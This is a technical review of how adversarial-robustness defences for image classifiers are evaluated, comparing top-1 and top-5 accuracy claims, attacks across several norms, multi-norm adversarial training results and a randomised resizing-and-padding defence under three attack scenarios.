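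All four attacked BaRT figures are therefore upper bounds, and probably loose ones. The comparison between top-1 and top-5 accuracy still holds, because both describe the classifier's answers to the same attacked images.

### A factor of 24 or a factor of 10

Raff and colleagues claim up to 24 times the accuracy of previous work. This figure compares top-1 accuracies, which are 36% for BaRT with ten transformations and 1.5% for the adversarially trained Inception-v3. The top-5 accuracies are 57% and 5.5%, a ratio of about 10.

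| | Top-1 ratio to the baseline | Top-5 ratio to the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| BaRT, 5 transformations | 10.7 | 9.3 |
| BaRT, 10 transformations | 24 | 10.4 |

NVIDIA's caption correctly identifies the 24 as a top-1 ratio, but the main text says that BaRT is 24 times more accurate than past defences "with a Top-5 accuracy of up to 57.1%". This puts the larger ratio, which is for top-1, next to the larger percentage, which is for top-5. A reader who combined them would infer that earlier defences had a top-5 accuracy of about 2.4%, when the table gives 5.5%.

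The ratio also depends heavily on a very small denominator. If the baseline had scored 3% instead of 1.5%, the factor would have been 12, with no change in BaRT's accuracy or the damage from the attack. The difference in percentage points is less sensitive to small changes in the baseline. BaRT's advantage is 34.5 points in top-1 and 51.5 in top-5, so top-5 now gives the more flattering comparison. The baseline uses Inception-v3 and BaRT uses ResNet50, so neither comparison isolates the effect of the defence.

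Sitawarin and colleagues presented their re-examination of BaRT by summarising the original result as a rise in accuracy from 1.5% to 36%. These figures are clearer than the ratio because readers can see both how poor the baseline was and that the defended classifier still got most attacked images wrong.

### What the attack was trying to do

A top-5 figure is hard to interpret without knowing whether the attack was designed to push the true label out of the top five. NVIDIA's account describes attacks that target a particular wrong label, but none designed to reduce top-5 accuracy.

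PGD usually works by raising the cross-entropy loss, which depends only on the probability the classifier gives to the true label. Suppose an attack reduces that probability to 1%. The true label then ranks second if one wrong label has the other 99%, but twenty-first if twenty wrong labels share the 99% equally. The loss is 4.6 in both cases, so raising the loss does not favour the second outcome, although only the second counts as a top-5 error.

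An ordinary attack can still greatly reduce top-5 accuracy. In NVIDIA's table, the undefended ResNet50 has a top-5 accuracy of 0.0% under attack, so the true label fell below fifth place on almost every image. With BaRT using five transformations, top-5 accuracy was 51% and top-1 accuracy was 16%, so the true label ranked second to fifth on 35% of images. An attack aimed at the top five might push many of these labels below fifth place, which could lower top-5 accuracy even if top-1 accuracy did not fall.

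### Attacks aimed at the top k

Tursynbek and colleagues measured how much the attacker's goal matters on undefended networks. They ran several attacks, including their own kFool with k set to 3 and to 5, on a small MNIST network and a CIFAR-10 network, and recorded how often the classifier's original label for an image dropped out of the top five.

| Attack | MNIST: label out of the top five | CIFAR-10: label out of the top five |
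|---|---|---|
| DeepFool, aimed at first place | 0% | 0% |
| FGSM, with a budget that changes about 90% of first labels | 6.2% | 43.7% |
| kFool, aimed at the top three | 9.4% | 5.0% |
| kFool, aimed at the top five | 99.8% | 99.6% |

On undefended networks, DeepFool changed the top-ranked label of every image but never removed the original label from the top five. Measured against the original labels, top-1 accuracy was therefore 0% and top-5 accuracy was 100%.

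Even an attack that tries to push the correct label out of the top three is a poor test of top-5 accuracy, because it stops as soon as the label reaches fourth place, which still counts as correct. The attack has to use the same k as the accuracy metric.

A top-k attack needs a larger perturbation than a top-1 attack, but on an undefended network the perturbation is still small. Tursynbek and colleagues compared the L-infinity versions of kFool, aimed at the top five, and DeepFool on an ImageNet network. The average L2 length of the perturbation was 0.61% of the image's own length for kFool and 0.24% for DeepFool, so removing the true label from the top five took a perturbation about two and a half times as large as removing it from first place. The largest change to any value was 0.33% of the image's largest value for kFool and 0.12% for DeepFool. ImageNet pictures have a largest value of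 about 250 on average, so kFool typically changed no value by more than about 0.8 on the scale of 0 to 255, a tenth of the usual budget of 8.

Tursynbek and colleagues also ran a top-k attack by Zhang and Wu, which builds on Carlini and Wagner's method. On ImageNet it succeeded on 99.9% of images, about as often as kFool in the same comparison, with perturbations about half as long (0.22% of the image's L2 length against 0.43%). It took 33 seconds per image, compared with 0.68 seconds for kFool. When testing a defence, the slower attack gives the better estimate of how little change is needed.

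A standard attack adapted to top-k can still be a weak test. In the same comparison, a top-k version of PGD succeeded on 99% of ImageNet images but on only 50% of CIFAR-10 images with k set to 3. In that CIFAR-10 test, kFool and Zhang and Wu's attack each succeeded on more than 99% of images. If a paper had used only this version of PGD, the undefended CIFAR-10 network would have appeared to keep the right label in its top three for half the images.

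Some attacks designed to change only the top prediction also push the original label out of the top k. Tursynbek and colleagues computed universal perturbations, single patterns that an attacker can add to any photograph, with an L-infinity budget of 10 out of 255. On 40,000 ImageNet photographs, a pattern computed with DeepFool pushed the original label out of the top three for 66% to 80% of images, depending on the network. Patterns computed with kFool, which targets the top three directly, did so for 67% to 86%. DeepFool run on a single image stops just past the nearest decision boundary, but a pattern that has to work on thousands of images pushes many of them well beyond it, often far enough to remove the original label from the top three.

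Adversarial training on ordinary top-1 examples also helps against top-k attacks. Tursynbek and colleagues found that kFool needed larger perturbations on adversarially trained ImageNet networks. A defence that really makes the true label harder to dislodge from first place should therefore do well on both top-1 and top-5 accuracy.

### A defence whose two versions change places

In *Bandlimiting Neural Networks Against Adversarial Attacks*, Lin, Ahmadi and Jiang (2019) tested a defence called post-averaging against attacks aimed at the top five predictions. They argue that a network divides the space of possible images into a vast number of tiny regions, most of which contain no training image, and that its answers in these regions can be arbitrary. Adversarial examples exploit such regions. Post-averaging therefore classifies an image by averaging the network's outputs over many points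 around it. The main experiments use 361 points (the image itself and six along each of 60 directions).

One way to choose the directions is at random. The other is to estimate which of the network's internal boundaries are closest and move at right angles to them. Lin and colleagues tested both on 5,000 ImageNet images, using the VGG16 network and an L-infinity budget of 8/255.

They first used attacks under a "top-1-miss" criterion, where the attack succeeds if the true label is no longer first. With random directions, the defence kept between 69.6% and 70.6% top-1 accuracy under four different attacks, compared with about 72% on unaltered images. Then they repeated the attacks under a "top-5-miss" criterion, where the true label must leave the top five. These are the accuracies of the defended network on the second set of attacked images:

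| Attack | Top-1, random directions | Top-1, boundary directions | Top-5, random directions | Top-5, boundary directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.9% | 67.9% | 91.1% | 88.6% |
| FGSM | 34.4% | 38.7% | 88.9% | 79.1% |
| PGD | 31.7% | 39.0% | 90.1% | 82.9% |
| DeepFool | 50.1% | 55.3% | 90.3% | 86.4% |
| Carlini and Wagner | 32.1% | 42.9% | 90.5% | 84.6% |

With random directions, top-5 accuracy falls by about one to two points, which Lin and colleagues report as a small performance loss. On the same images, top-1 accuracy falls by 22 to 40 points, and under three of the four attacks the network loses more than half of its correct top-1 predictions.

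The choice of metric also decides which version looks better under attack. Random directions give higher top-5 accuracy under every attack, while boundary directions give higher top-1 accuracy. On unaltered images, random directions do better by both metrics. Lin and colleagues say that random directions lose almost no accuracy on unaltered images and only a little under attack, which is right for top-5 accuracy.

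These results also weaken Lin and colleagues' headline claim that post-averaging defends against over 95% of adversarial examples, which is based on the share of successful attacks on the original network that the defended network classifies correctly. With the same budget and defence, the defended network's top-1 accuracy is 70.5% under the top-1-miss version of PGD but 31.7% under the top-5-miss version. The lower figure is the tighter bound on top-1 robustness, so 70.5% overstates it by at least 38 points.

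Top-5-miss attacks, which push the true label out of the top five, lower top-1 accuracy more than top-1-miss attacks, which only push it out of first place. This is probably because a top-1-miss attack can stop just across the nearest boundary, where averaging over the surroundings easily restores the right answer. A top-5-miss attack has to go further, so the averaging brings the true label back into the top five but often not to first place. Lin and colleagues note that top-5-miss examples are much stronger, even though they are easier to defend against as measured by top-5 accuracy.

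None of these attacks was adaptive. Lin and colleagues gave the attacker complete knowledge of the target model, but that model was the original VGG16 without the averaging. They ran standard attacks on it, then checked how many of the resulting images still fooled the network with the defence in place. An adaptive attacker would compute the gradient through the average and, if the defence picks its directions at random, draw new ones at each step. Post-averaging might keep far less than 90% top-5 accuracy against such an attack.

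The vanilla attacks worked well on the network they were computed for, the undefended VGG16. From the counts in the paper, the top-5-miss version of PGD succeeded on 98.9% of the images whose correct label was in the network's top five, and DeepFool succeeded on 94.2%. Carlini and Wagner's attack succeeded on only 67.2%, although its top-1-miss version had succeeded on 99.8% of the images that the network labelled correctly. The undefended network therefore kept a top-5 accuracy of 30% under the top-5-miss version of Carlini and Wagner's attack, compared with 1% under PGD.

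### Whether top-5 suits ImageNet

Lin and colleagues consider top-5 accuracy usually more reasonable for ImageNet, because many of its classes are easy to confuse and many of its photographs have more than one valid label. Tursynbek and colleagues add that search engines, recommendation systems and commercial image-recognition services often return several likely labels instead of one. If a user sees five labels, an attack that swaps the first two does very little harm compared with one that removes the correct label from the list. Top-5 accuracy under a top-5 attack is the appropriate measure for such a system, but it is much less suitable for a system that acts on the first label alone.

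Some images have more than one valid label, which justifies some gap between top-1 and top-5 accuracy. Accuracy on unaltered images gives a rough idea of its size. With BaRT, the true label ranks second to fifth on 20% of unaltered images. This includes both plain errors and harmless cases, where the first label is also valid or nearly so. Under attack, the share is 21% when BaRT uses ten transformations and 35% when it uses five. With post-averaging, it rises from 19% on unaltered images to 58% under PGD. The attacks do not change how many photographs have several valid labels.

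Some of the additional errors may still be harmless. An attack often moves an image to whichever wrong label is easiest to reach, and for a photograph of a German shepherd that may be another breed of dog. Another attack might make the classifier label the same photograph a fire engine. Top-1 accuracy counts both results as errors, and top-5 accuracy counts both as correct if "German shepherd" is still among the top five labels, so neither metric can distinguish them.

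Athalye and colleagues used random target classes on ImageNet, which avoids this problem because a class chosen at random from the thousand is rarely a near-synonym of the correct one. Confusion between similar breeds therefore cannot explain a high attack success rate, so such a rate is convincing evidence against a defence.

A low targeted success rate is much weaker evidence for a defence than a high one is against it. NVIDIA reports that two targeted attacks on BaRT had a success rate of 0% with ten transformations. It also reports that the classifier's top-1 accuracy under attack with ten transformations was 36%, down from 65% on unaltered images. Even by the more forgiving top-5 metric, the true label was missing 43% of the time, up from 15%. An attacker who could not make BaRT give a chosen wrong answer could still often make it give some other wrong answer, which the targeted success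 rate does not count.

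## Experiments that test one defence under several norms

Several papers have tested classifiers defended in one norm against attacks in another. Networks trained against L-infinity attacks have mostly done badly under L1 attacks and, on handwritten digits, under L2 attacks too. Some tests that seemed to show the opposite used attacks that could not find the adversarial examples.

### The L-infinity-trained MNIST network

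Mądry and colleagues trained an MNIST network on PGD examples in which each pixel could change by up to 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1. They reported more than 89% accuracy against their strongest attacks. They also invited other researchers to attack the network under the same limit.

Sharma and Chen (2017), in *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-based Adversarial Examples*, dropped that limit. Their main attack, the elastic-net attack (EAD), extends Carlini and Wagner's by penalising the L1 size of the change as well as its L2 size, which favours large changes to a few pixels. They computed adversarial examples on three undefended networks and checked how many of 1,000 also fooled the defended one. A confidence setting controls how far the wrong label's score must exceed the others on the undefended networks. Raising it usually makes the examples transfer better, but it also makes the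 changes larger.

| Untargeted attack | Success rate | Average L1 size | Average L2 size | Average L-infinity size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner, confidence 10 | 4.9% | 23.2 | 1.7 | 0.42 |
| EAD, confidence 10 | 39.9% | 19.2 | 2.6 | 0.80 |
| Carlini and Wagner, confidence 50 | 99.1% | 78.7 | 5.6 | 0.94 |
| EAD, confidence 50 | 99.6% | 57.7 | 5.8 | 1.00 |
| PGD, budget 0.8 | 99.9% | 270.5 | 13.3 | 0.80 |

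These successes do not refute the 89% figure, because the average change in every row exceeds 0.3 in L-infinity. Sharma and Chen's point was that L-infinity size is a poor guide to how altered an image looks. At an L-infinity size of 0.8, their EAD examples look much cleaner than the PGD ones, though that judgement rests on a few sample images, not a study with viewers. The near-total success rates also needed large changes. An L1 size of 57.7 is equivalent to switching about 58 of the image's 784 pixels between black and white, while later tests on MNIST usually allow an L1 size of about 10.

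Training with a larger L-infinity budget would not solve the problem. When Sharma and Chen retrained the network with a budget of 0.4, its accuracy fell to 11.35% even on unaltered images, the same score a network gets on MNIST by always predicting "1". With a budget of 0.5 or more, no classifier can succeed, because the attacker can turn every image the same uniform grey. Protecting against a change of 0.8 to a few pixels therefore requires a limit in some other norm.

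Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, tested the same defence more systematically. For each image and network, they ran many attacks and kept the smallest successful change in L2, L-infinity and L0 (the number of pixels changed). In L2 and L0, the changes needed to fool the defended network were as small as those for undefended networks.

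Schott and colleagues also offered an explanation for the L-infinity robustness of the network trained by Mądry and colleagues. Nearly all MNIST pixels are either black or white, so rounding each pixel to the nearer of the two removes any change below 0.5. They found that Mądry's network did little better in L-infinity than an ordinary network with this rounding step. Rounding doesn't stop an attacker from turning a few black pixels white, which is a small change in L0 and L1.

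Schott and colleagues proposed a defence that learns a separate model of what each digit looks like and picks the digit whose model best accounts for the image. They tested one version with rounding and one without, and claimed the best results so far in L0, L2 and L-infinity. Tramèr and Boneh point out that each version was strong in only one of L-infinity and L2. Even within L-infinity, the ranking depended on the budget. The network of Mądry and colleagues did better at 0.3, but the version with rounding would have done better at 0.35.

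### Training against several kinds of attack

Tramèr and Boneh asked whether one network could learn to resist several kinds of attack. For each training image, they computed an adversarial example of every kind. Their "max" scheme trains only on the example with the highest loss, and their "avg" scheme trains on all of them. Both require more computation as the number of attack types grows, because they run every attack on every training image.

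This needed a fast L1 attack, and the L1 version of PGD is slow. The steepest step in L1 puts the whole change into the one pixel with the largest gradient, so 20 steps can alter at most 20 pixels. Tramèr and Boneh designed the Sparse L1 Descent attack (SLIDE) to spread each step over more pixels:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss and keep only the values whose gradients are largest in absolute size, for instance the top 1%.
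2. Ignore any value that is already at 0 or 1 and would have to move further out.
3. Move all the remaining values by the same amount, each in the direction that raises the loss.
4. If the total change exceeds the L1 budget, project it back onto the budget.

When the fraction of values changed at each step was fixed during training, the network learned to resist that version of the attack but not others. The fraction was therefore drawn at random for each attack, between the top 0.5% and the top 20%, or about 15 to 614 of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image.

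The MNIST budgets were 0.3 for L-infinity, 10 for L1 and 2 for L2. These are the accuracies on 1,000 test images, taking the worst of several attacks in each norm:

| Training | No attack | L-infinity | L1 | L2 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.4% | 0.0% | 12.4% | 8.5% | 0.0% |
| L-infinity only | 99.1% | 91.1% | 12.1% | 11.3% | 6.8% |
| L1 only | 98.9% | 0.0% | 78.5% | 50.6% | 0.0% |
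| L2 only | 98.5% | 0.4% | 68.0% | 71.8% | 0.4% |
| All three, "avg" | 97.3% | 76.7% | 53.9% | 58.3% | 49.9% |
| All three, "max" | 97.2% | 71.7% | 62.6% | 56.0% | 52.4% |

The L-infinity-trained network is about as weak in L1 and L2 as the ordinary one, which agrees with Schott and colleagues' finding for L2. Training on either L1 or L2 gives substantial robustness in both norms and almost none in L-infinity.

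On MNIST, the "max" network's union accuracy is 19 points below 71.8%, the lowest of the specialists' scores. If robustness to one attack did not reduce robustness to the others, a single network could match each specialist in its own norm, and its union accuracy could be as high as that lowest score.

The increase in error was usually smaller, at 5 to 10 points. On CIFAR-10, the L-infinity specialist scored 71.0% in its own norm with a budget of 4/255, and the L1 specialist scored 66.2% in its own norm with a budget of 2,000/255 (about 7.8). The "max" network had a union accuracy of 61.1%, about 5 points below the 66.2% ceiling. It got 100% of its training examples right, so the trade-off appeared only on new images. Tramèr and Boneh suggest that the network may have memorised more because it failed to find features that resist both attacks.

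### When the attack in the second norm is too weak

The 12.1% and 11.3% in the table above depended on using more than one kind of attack. Besides gradient-based attacks, Tramèr and Boneh ran gradient-free attacks, which use only the label the classifier returns. One was the Pointwise Attack of Schott and colleagues, which adds random black and white pixels until the classifier mislabels the image. It then goes through the altered pixels repeatedly, restoring each one if the image would still be mislabelled, and stops when it can restore no more. For L2, Tramèr and Boneh used another label-only attack, the Boundary Attack.

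| MNIST network | L1: SLIDE (gradient) | L1: Pointwise (gradient-free) | L2: PGD (gradient) | L2: Boundary (gradient-free) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 13.0% | 72.1% | 11.0% | 31.0% |
| L-infinity only | 66.9% | 15.0% | 78.1% | 14.0% |
| L1 only | 78.6% | 91.6% | 53.0% | 69.7% |
| L2 only | 70.4% | 89.7% | 74.7% | 81.7% |
| All three, "max" | 72.1% | 69.6% | 75.7% | 59.7% |

A paper that tested the L-infinity-trained network in L2 using PGD alone would have reported 78.1%, higher than the 74.7% of the network trained for L2. With all the L2 attacks included, the two networks score 11.3% and 71.8%. A weak second test like this can mislead more than no second test, because a careful reader who sees no L2 result knows that the L2 robustness is unknown, while the PGD result would have suggested that it was high.

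The cause is gradient masking, which Tramèr and Boneh traced to the network's first layer. That layer had learned filters that output zero for any pixel below about 0.3. Most MNIST pixels are black, with a value of 0, so an L-infinity attacker with a budget of 0.3 cannot raise them far enough to activate the filters. An L1 or L2 attacker can raise a few pixels well past 0.3, but the filters' gradient is also zero at a pixel value of 0, so PGD gets no information about which pixels to raise. The loss stays flat until a pixel crosses the threshold, then rises sharply. The gradient-free attacks find these jumps by trying large changes and checking the label.

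Gradient-based attacks alone also overestimated the robustness of the "max" network, which was trained on all three norms. Under those attacks, it kept at least 70% accuracy in each norm. Adding gradient-free attacks lowered its accuracy to 56.0% in L2 and 62.6% in L1. Its union accuracy, which counts an image as correct only if it withstands the attacks in every norm, was 52.4%. Part of the gap between 70% and 52.4% comes from this stricter count, but the drop within L2 comes entirely from the added attacks.

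Adversarial training with one-step attacks was already known to cause gradient masking. This network learned to mask its gradients when trained on attacks with up to 100 steps. The networks trained only on L1 or only on L2 did not, although doing so would have lowered their training loss.

A test in a new norm needs both gradient-based and gradient-free attacks, because gradient-free attacks alone can overstate robustness. On CIFAR-10, the L-infinity-trained network kept 52.7% accuracy under the gradient-free L1 Pointwise Attack, but only 19.4% under SLIDE and 17.6% under EAD, which are both gradient-based. A paper that used only the Pointwise Attack would have overstated the network's L1 robustness by at least 35 points. The ordinary MNIST network shows a similar gap, with 72.1% accuracy under the Pointwise Attack and 13.0% under SLIDE.

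### Union accuracy with proofs

All these figures are upper bounds. *Provable robustness against all adversarial lp-perturbations for p ≥ 1* (Croce and Hein, 2019) also computes lower bounds on union accuracy. Its training method, MMR-Universal, pushes the decision boundaries and the edges of the network's linear regions away from each training image in both L1 and L-infinity distance. Verification software then checks each test image for adversarial examples in each norm.

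| Dataset | Budgets: L1, L2, L-infinity | No attack | Proven union accuracy | Union accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1, 0.3, 0.1 | 97.0% | 79.2% | 87.6% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 1, 0.3, 0.1 | 81.4% | 47.1% | 56.5% |
| German traffic signs | 3, 0.2, 4/255 | 84.0% | 47.6% | 48.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2, 0.1, 2/255 | 53.0% | 35.4% | 36.2% |

On the last two datasets, the proof and the attacks leave less than one percentage point of uncertainty. This precision comes with a small budget and a low starting accuracy. The CIFAR-10 budgets are between a sixth and a quarter of the common ones, and the network mislabels nearly half of the unaltered images.

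Methods designed to prove robustness in a single norm proved little or no robustness for the union of norms. One CIFAR-10 network, trained with an L-infinity version of the same approach plus adversarial training, kept 49.2% union accuracy under attack, but its proven union accuracy was 0%. It may well be more robust than the MMR-Universal network. The comparison is firmer on traffic signs, because the MMR-Universal network's proven union accuracy of 47.6% is higher than the union accuracy under attack of every other network except one adversarially trained on all three norms.

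### Raising union accuracy by fine-tuning

At the usual budgets, the best results come from adversarial training without proofs. Croce and Hein (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single lp-Threat Models*, the published version of their fine-tuning paper, started from networks that other researchers had trained for one norm. These are the results on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, with the common budgets, for one very large architecture, WideResNet-70-16:

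| Training | L-infinity | L2 | L1 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity only | 65.6% | 66.9% | 8.1% | 8.1% |
| L-infinity, then fine-tuned for several norms | 54.3% | 78.2% | 58.3% | 51.2% |
| L2 only | 43.1% | 81.7% | 34.6% | 32.4% |
| L2, then fine-tuned for several norms | 51.9% | 79.2% | 58.8% | 49.7% |

The L-infinity-trained network scores about 66% in both L-infinity and L2, but only 8.1% in L1. A paper that tested only the first two norms, even with strong attacks, would have good reason to think that the defence carries over. On CIFAR-10, L2 is the easier second test for an L-infinity defence, and passing it is weak evidence of robustness in L1.

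Croce and Hein's method, extreme norm adversarial training (E-AT), runs either an L1 or an L-infinity attack on each batch of images, favouring the norm in which the network currently makes more errors. It leaves out L2 attacks because, by the convex-hull argument, robustness in L1 and L-infinity should carry over to L2. The fine-tuning took three epochs, or passes through the training data.

They compared E-AT with four other multi-norm methods. Stochastic adversarial training (SAT) picks one of the three norms at random for each batch. Multi steepest descent (MSD) builds a single adversarial example and, at each step of the attack, tries an update in all three norms and keeps the one that raises the loss most. The others are the "avg" and "max" schemes. Each method fine-tuned a smaller CIFAR-10 network, which began with a union accuracy of 7.7%, for three epochs:

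| Method | Union accuracy | Seconds per epoch |
|---|---|---|
| SAT | 41.0% | 161 |
| "Avg" | 40.6% | 479 |
| "Max" | 42.2% | 466 |
| MSD | 42.6% | 306 |
| E-AT | 42.2% | 160 |

The results of E-AT, "max" and MSD differ by less than the spread of E-AT's repeated runs, so E-AT's advantage is its speed, which made larger datasets practical. On ImageNet, with budgets of 4/255 for L-infinity, 2 for L2 and 255 for L1, one epoch of E-AT raised the union accuracy of an L-infinity-trained ResNet-50 from 0.0% to 21.7%, and that of a transformer, XCiT-S, from 2.7% to 26.7%.

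Jiang and Singh noticed that fine-tuning on L1 examples quickly reduces a network's L-infinity robustness. Their method, RAMP, computes an example in each norm for every image. Where the network labels the L-infinity example correctly, RAMP penalises differences between its outputs for that example and the L1 example. When Jiang and Singh fine-tuned the same WideResNet-70-16, RAMP gave a union accuracy of 53.3% and E-AT gave 51.6%. For a smaller network trained from scratch, RAMP reached 44.6% and "max" 44.0%, a difference no larger than the variation between runs.

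On ImageNet, Jiang and Singh report 29.1% for XCiT-S with RAMP and 23.4% with E-AT. For ResNet-50, they report 20.9% with RAMP and 17.8% with E-AT. But Croce and Hein had reported higher E-AT scores for the same two starting networks with the same budgets: 26.7% for XCiT-S and 21.7% for ResNet-50. Against those earlier figures, RAMP's lead on XCiT-S shrinks from 5.7 points to 2.4, and its lead on ResNet-50 disappears. Jiang and Singh used the full test set and the full AutoAttack suite, while Croce and Hein used only two of its attacks. The stricter test may account for the lower E-AT scores, so comparing results within one paper is more reliable than comparing them across the two.

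### The same method at other budgets

A union accuracy depends on three budgets, and changing one of them can matter more than changing the defence. Jiang and Singh trained the same small CIFAR-10 architecture from scratch with different budgets:

| Budgets: L1, L2, L-infinity | E-AT | "Max" | RAMP | Norm with RAMP's lowest accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 0.5, 2/255 | 55.4% | 56.4% | 59.1% | L1 |
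| 12, 0.5, 8/255 | 42.4% | 44.0% | 44.6% | L-infinity |
| 12, 1.5, 8/255 | 25.5% | 35.6% | 37.1% | L2 |

RAMP's score varies by 22 points across the rows, while the largest difference between methods in the first two rows is under 4 points. E-AT falls well behind in the last row because it never trains on L2 attacks. The convex-hull argument covers L2 changes only up to about 0.6, and the budget in that row allows changes up to 1.5.

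*S2O*, from March 2026, adds a penalty based on the statistics of the network's weights to the RAMP framework. It claims the best union accuracy at the budgets in the first and last rows, where the best earlier scores were about 60% and 37%. *Robust CurveMoE*, from August 2026, combines several expert networks in a way that depends on the image. It reports a union accuracy of 18.23% on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, and 39.65% on a 100-class version of ImageNet, compared with 15.86% and 37.52% for the better of its two baselines. The relevant result is this gain of just over two points on each dataset. The 39.65% can't be compared directly with RAMP's 29.1%, which is for ImageNet with all 1,000 classes.

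On the same CIFAR-10 architecture, accuracy under attack rose from 8.1% with single-norm training to 53.3% with multi-norm training, but the attacker still succeeds on nearly half of the images. Gains since 2022 have been much smaller.

### Rotations and other changes

None of these norms measures a rotation well, because turning a photograph by a few degrees changes many pixels by large amounts, although a person barely notices. Tramèr and Boneh let an attacker either use the L-infinity budget or rotate the image by up to 30 degrees and shift it by up to three pixels. The L-infinity-trained networks, which had scored about 91% on MNIST and 71% on CIFAR-10, fell to 0.2% and 8.7%. Networks trained only on rotations and shifts scored 0.0% on both datasets because they had no L-infinity robustness. Networks given "max" training on both kinds of attack scored 83.8% and 65.7%.

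An attacker who combines two types of perturbation on one image lowers accuracy further. When Tramèr and Boneh split the budget between a rotation and L-infinity noise, accuracy fell from 83.8% to 62.6% on MNIST and from 65.7% to 56.0% on CIFAR-10. Mixing L1 and L-infinity changes on CIFAR-10 lowered the "max" network's accuracy only from 61.1% to 58.0%, which is close to their proven result for linear classifiers, where mixing gains the attacker nothing.

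Training on several norms helps somewhat against attacks not used in training. Croce and Hein tested CIFAR-10 networks against eight such attacks, including stickers, picture frames, and artificial fog and snow. An L-infinity-trained network withstood all eight on 2.0% of images, and a network trained with E-AT withstood them on 15.9%. The E-AT network is still not robust to an attacker who can choose among the eight.

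### What a single-norm claim can support

A paper may reasonably claim robustness in only one norm. The claim "This network keeps 89% accuracy when every pixel may change by at most 0.3" is precise enough to refute. Schott and colleagues report that by 2018 the best attack had lowered the MNIST network's accuracy only to 88.79%. The claim still held, although the same network was nearly defenceless in other norms. Schott and colleagues say that the network "overfits" to L-infinity. Tramèr and Boneh call that description somewhat unfair, since the network does exactly what it was trained to do, and add that the trade-off between norms may be unavoidable.

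Demanding robustness to everything would also make claims harder to test, because a researcher can evaluate a defence against L1 and L2 attacks, rotations and fog and still leave out something an attacker could do. Carlini prefers sound incremental claims to claims of robustness against everything. The record of published defences supports this preference, because later work can build on a narrow claim that survives attack. For example, an L-infinity-trained network with almost no L1 robustness needed only three epochs of fine-tuning to become robust in several norms, whereas Croce and Hein found that fine-tuning an ordinary network in the same way did not give competitive results.

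A defence specialised for one norm may be the better choice if something outside the classifier limits the attacker to one kind of change. Fine-tuning made the WideResNet-70-16 more robust in L1 and L2 but lowered its L-infinity accuracy by 11 points, which would make it a worse choice for a system whose attackers could make only small changes to each pixel.

This argument supports single-norm claims that state their norm and budget, but not papers that omit both and call the network "robust". Mądry and colleagues state their L-infinity budget, but they also describe their networks as "robust to a wide range of adversarial attacks" and conclude that "secure neural networks are within reach". The MNIST network did resist a wide range of attack algorithms, but a reader who took the phrase to include a wide range of changes to the image would have expected far more than 12% accuracy under L1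 attacks.

Comparing scores from different norms can also overstate how good a defence is, even when both scores are correct. In the WideResNet-70-16 table, one network scores 81.7% in L2 and another 65.6% in L-infinity, but the 16-point difference does not mean that the first is the better defence. The budgets allow different changes, and no conversion makes an L2 length of 0.5 equivalent to an L-infinity size of 8/255. On the same tests, the L2-trained network does better in L2 and L1, and the L-infinity-trained one does better in L-infinity by 22 points. If a paper proposed an L2 defence and ranked it above an L-infinity defence because 81.7 is larger than 65.6, the ranking would reflect differences between the tests as much as differences between the defences.

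## One randomised defence under three attack scenarios

Anyone evaluating a randomised defence has to decide how far the attacks should account for its random choices. *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) tested one such defence under three scenarios, which it called vanilla, single-pattern and ensemble-pattern attacks. The networks and attack algorithms were the same in each, so the paper's tables show what a reader would miss if one scenario were left out.

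### Random resizing and padding

The defence applies two random steps to each image before an unmodified ImageNet network classifies it. The first step resizes the 299 by 299 pixel image to a random size from 299 to 330 pixels. The second places the resized image at a random position in a frame of 331 by 331 pixels and fills the rest with zeros.

An image n pixels wide fits into the frame at 331 − n + 1 horizontal positions and the same number of vertical ones. A 299-pixel image therefore has 33 × 33 = 1,089 possible positions, and a 330-pixel image has 2 × 2 = 4. The 32 sizes together allow 12,528 patterns.

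Xie and colleagues reasoned that many-step attacks fit their perturbations so closely to one network that a slight change of scale or position should spoil them. One-step attacks such as FGSM fit less closely and transfer better. To defend against these, they combined randomisation with an adversarially trained network.

The defence reduces accuracy only slightly on unaltered images. Inception-v3 with the random steps classified 97.3% of the test images correctly, and a larger network, Inception-ResNet-v2, classified 99.3%. Both had scored 100% without the defence, because Xie and colleagues had kept only images that all their networks classified correctly.

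### How each scenario builds its target

In all three scenarios, the attacker computes adversarial examples on a "target model" and knows its structure and parameters completely. Xie and colleagues then gave the finished images to the defended network, which drew its own random sizes and positions. Only the target model changes between scenarios:

- In the vanilla attack, it is the bare network.
- In the single-pattern attack, it is the network with one fixed pattern. The image keeps its original size and sits in the centre of the frame, with 16 pixels of zeros on every side.
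- In the ensemble-pattern attack, it is the network with 21 fixed patterns. The image appears at 299, 307, 315 and 323 pixels, each time in the four corners and the centre, and once at 331 pixels, where it fills the frame.

The defence never draws the 331-pixel pattern, so the ensemble-pattern attack covers 20 of the 12,528 patterns the defence can draw. If the defence picks a size and then a position, each with equal probabilities, it draws one of those 20 about once in 350 images. For nearly every image, the attack therefore succeeds only if its perturbation also works on a pattern the attacker never tried.

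Xie and colleagues chose 21 patterns as a compromise, because computation and memory use grow almost in proportion to the number of patterns. For the same reason, they ran this attack on only 500 images, drawn at random from the 5,000 they used for the other two attacks.

### Results for Inception-v3

These are the top-1 accuracies of Inception-v3 with the defence in place. FGSM-10 is FGSM with an L-infinity budget of 10 on the 0 to 255 scale.

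| Attack | Vanilla | Single-pattern | Ensemble-pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner | 96.9% | 97.4% | 62.9% |
| DeepFool | 98.3% | 98.2% | 81.3% |
| FGSM-10 | 52.4% | 51.8% | 32.8% |

Going from one pattern to 21 lowers accuracy under Carlini and Wagner's attack by more than 34 points, which is more than sampling error can explain. With 5,000 images, the 95% margin of error is about ±0.5 points for a score near 97% and ±1.4 points for one near 52%. With 500 images, it is about ±4 points for 62.9% and 32.8%, and ±3.4 points for 81.3%.

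Xie and colleagues tested four networks against five attacks, counting FGSM at budgets of 2, 5 and 10 as three. In all 20 combinations, accuracy was 5.6 to 34 points lower under the ensemble-pattern attack than under the vanilla attack.

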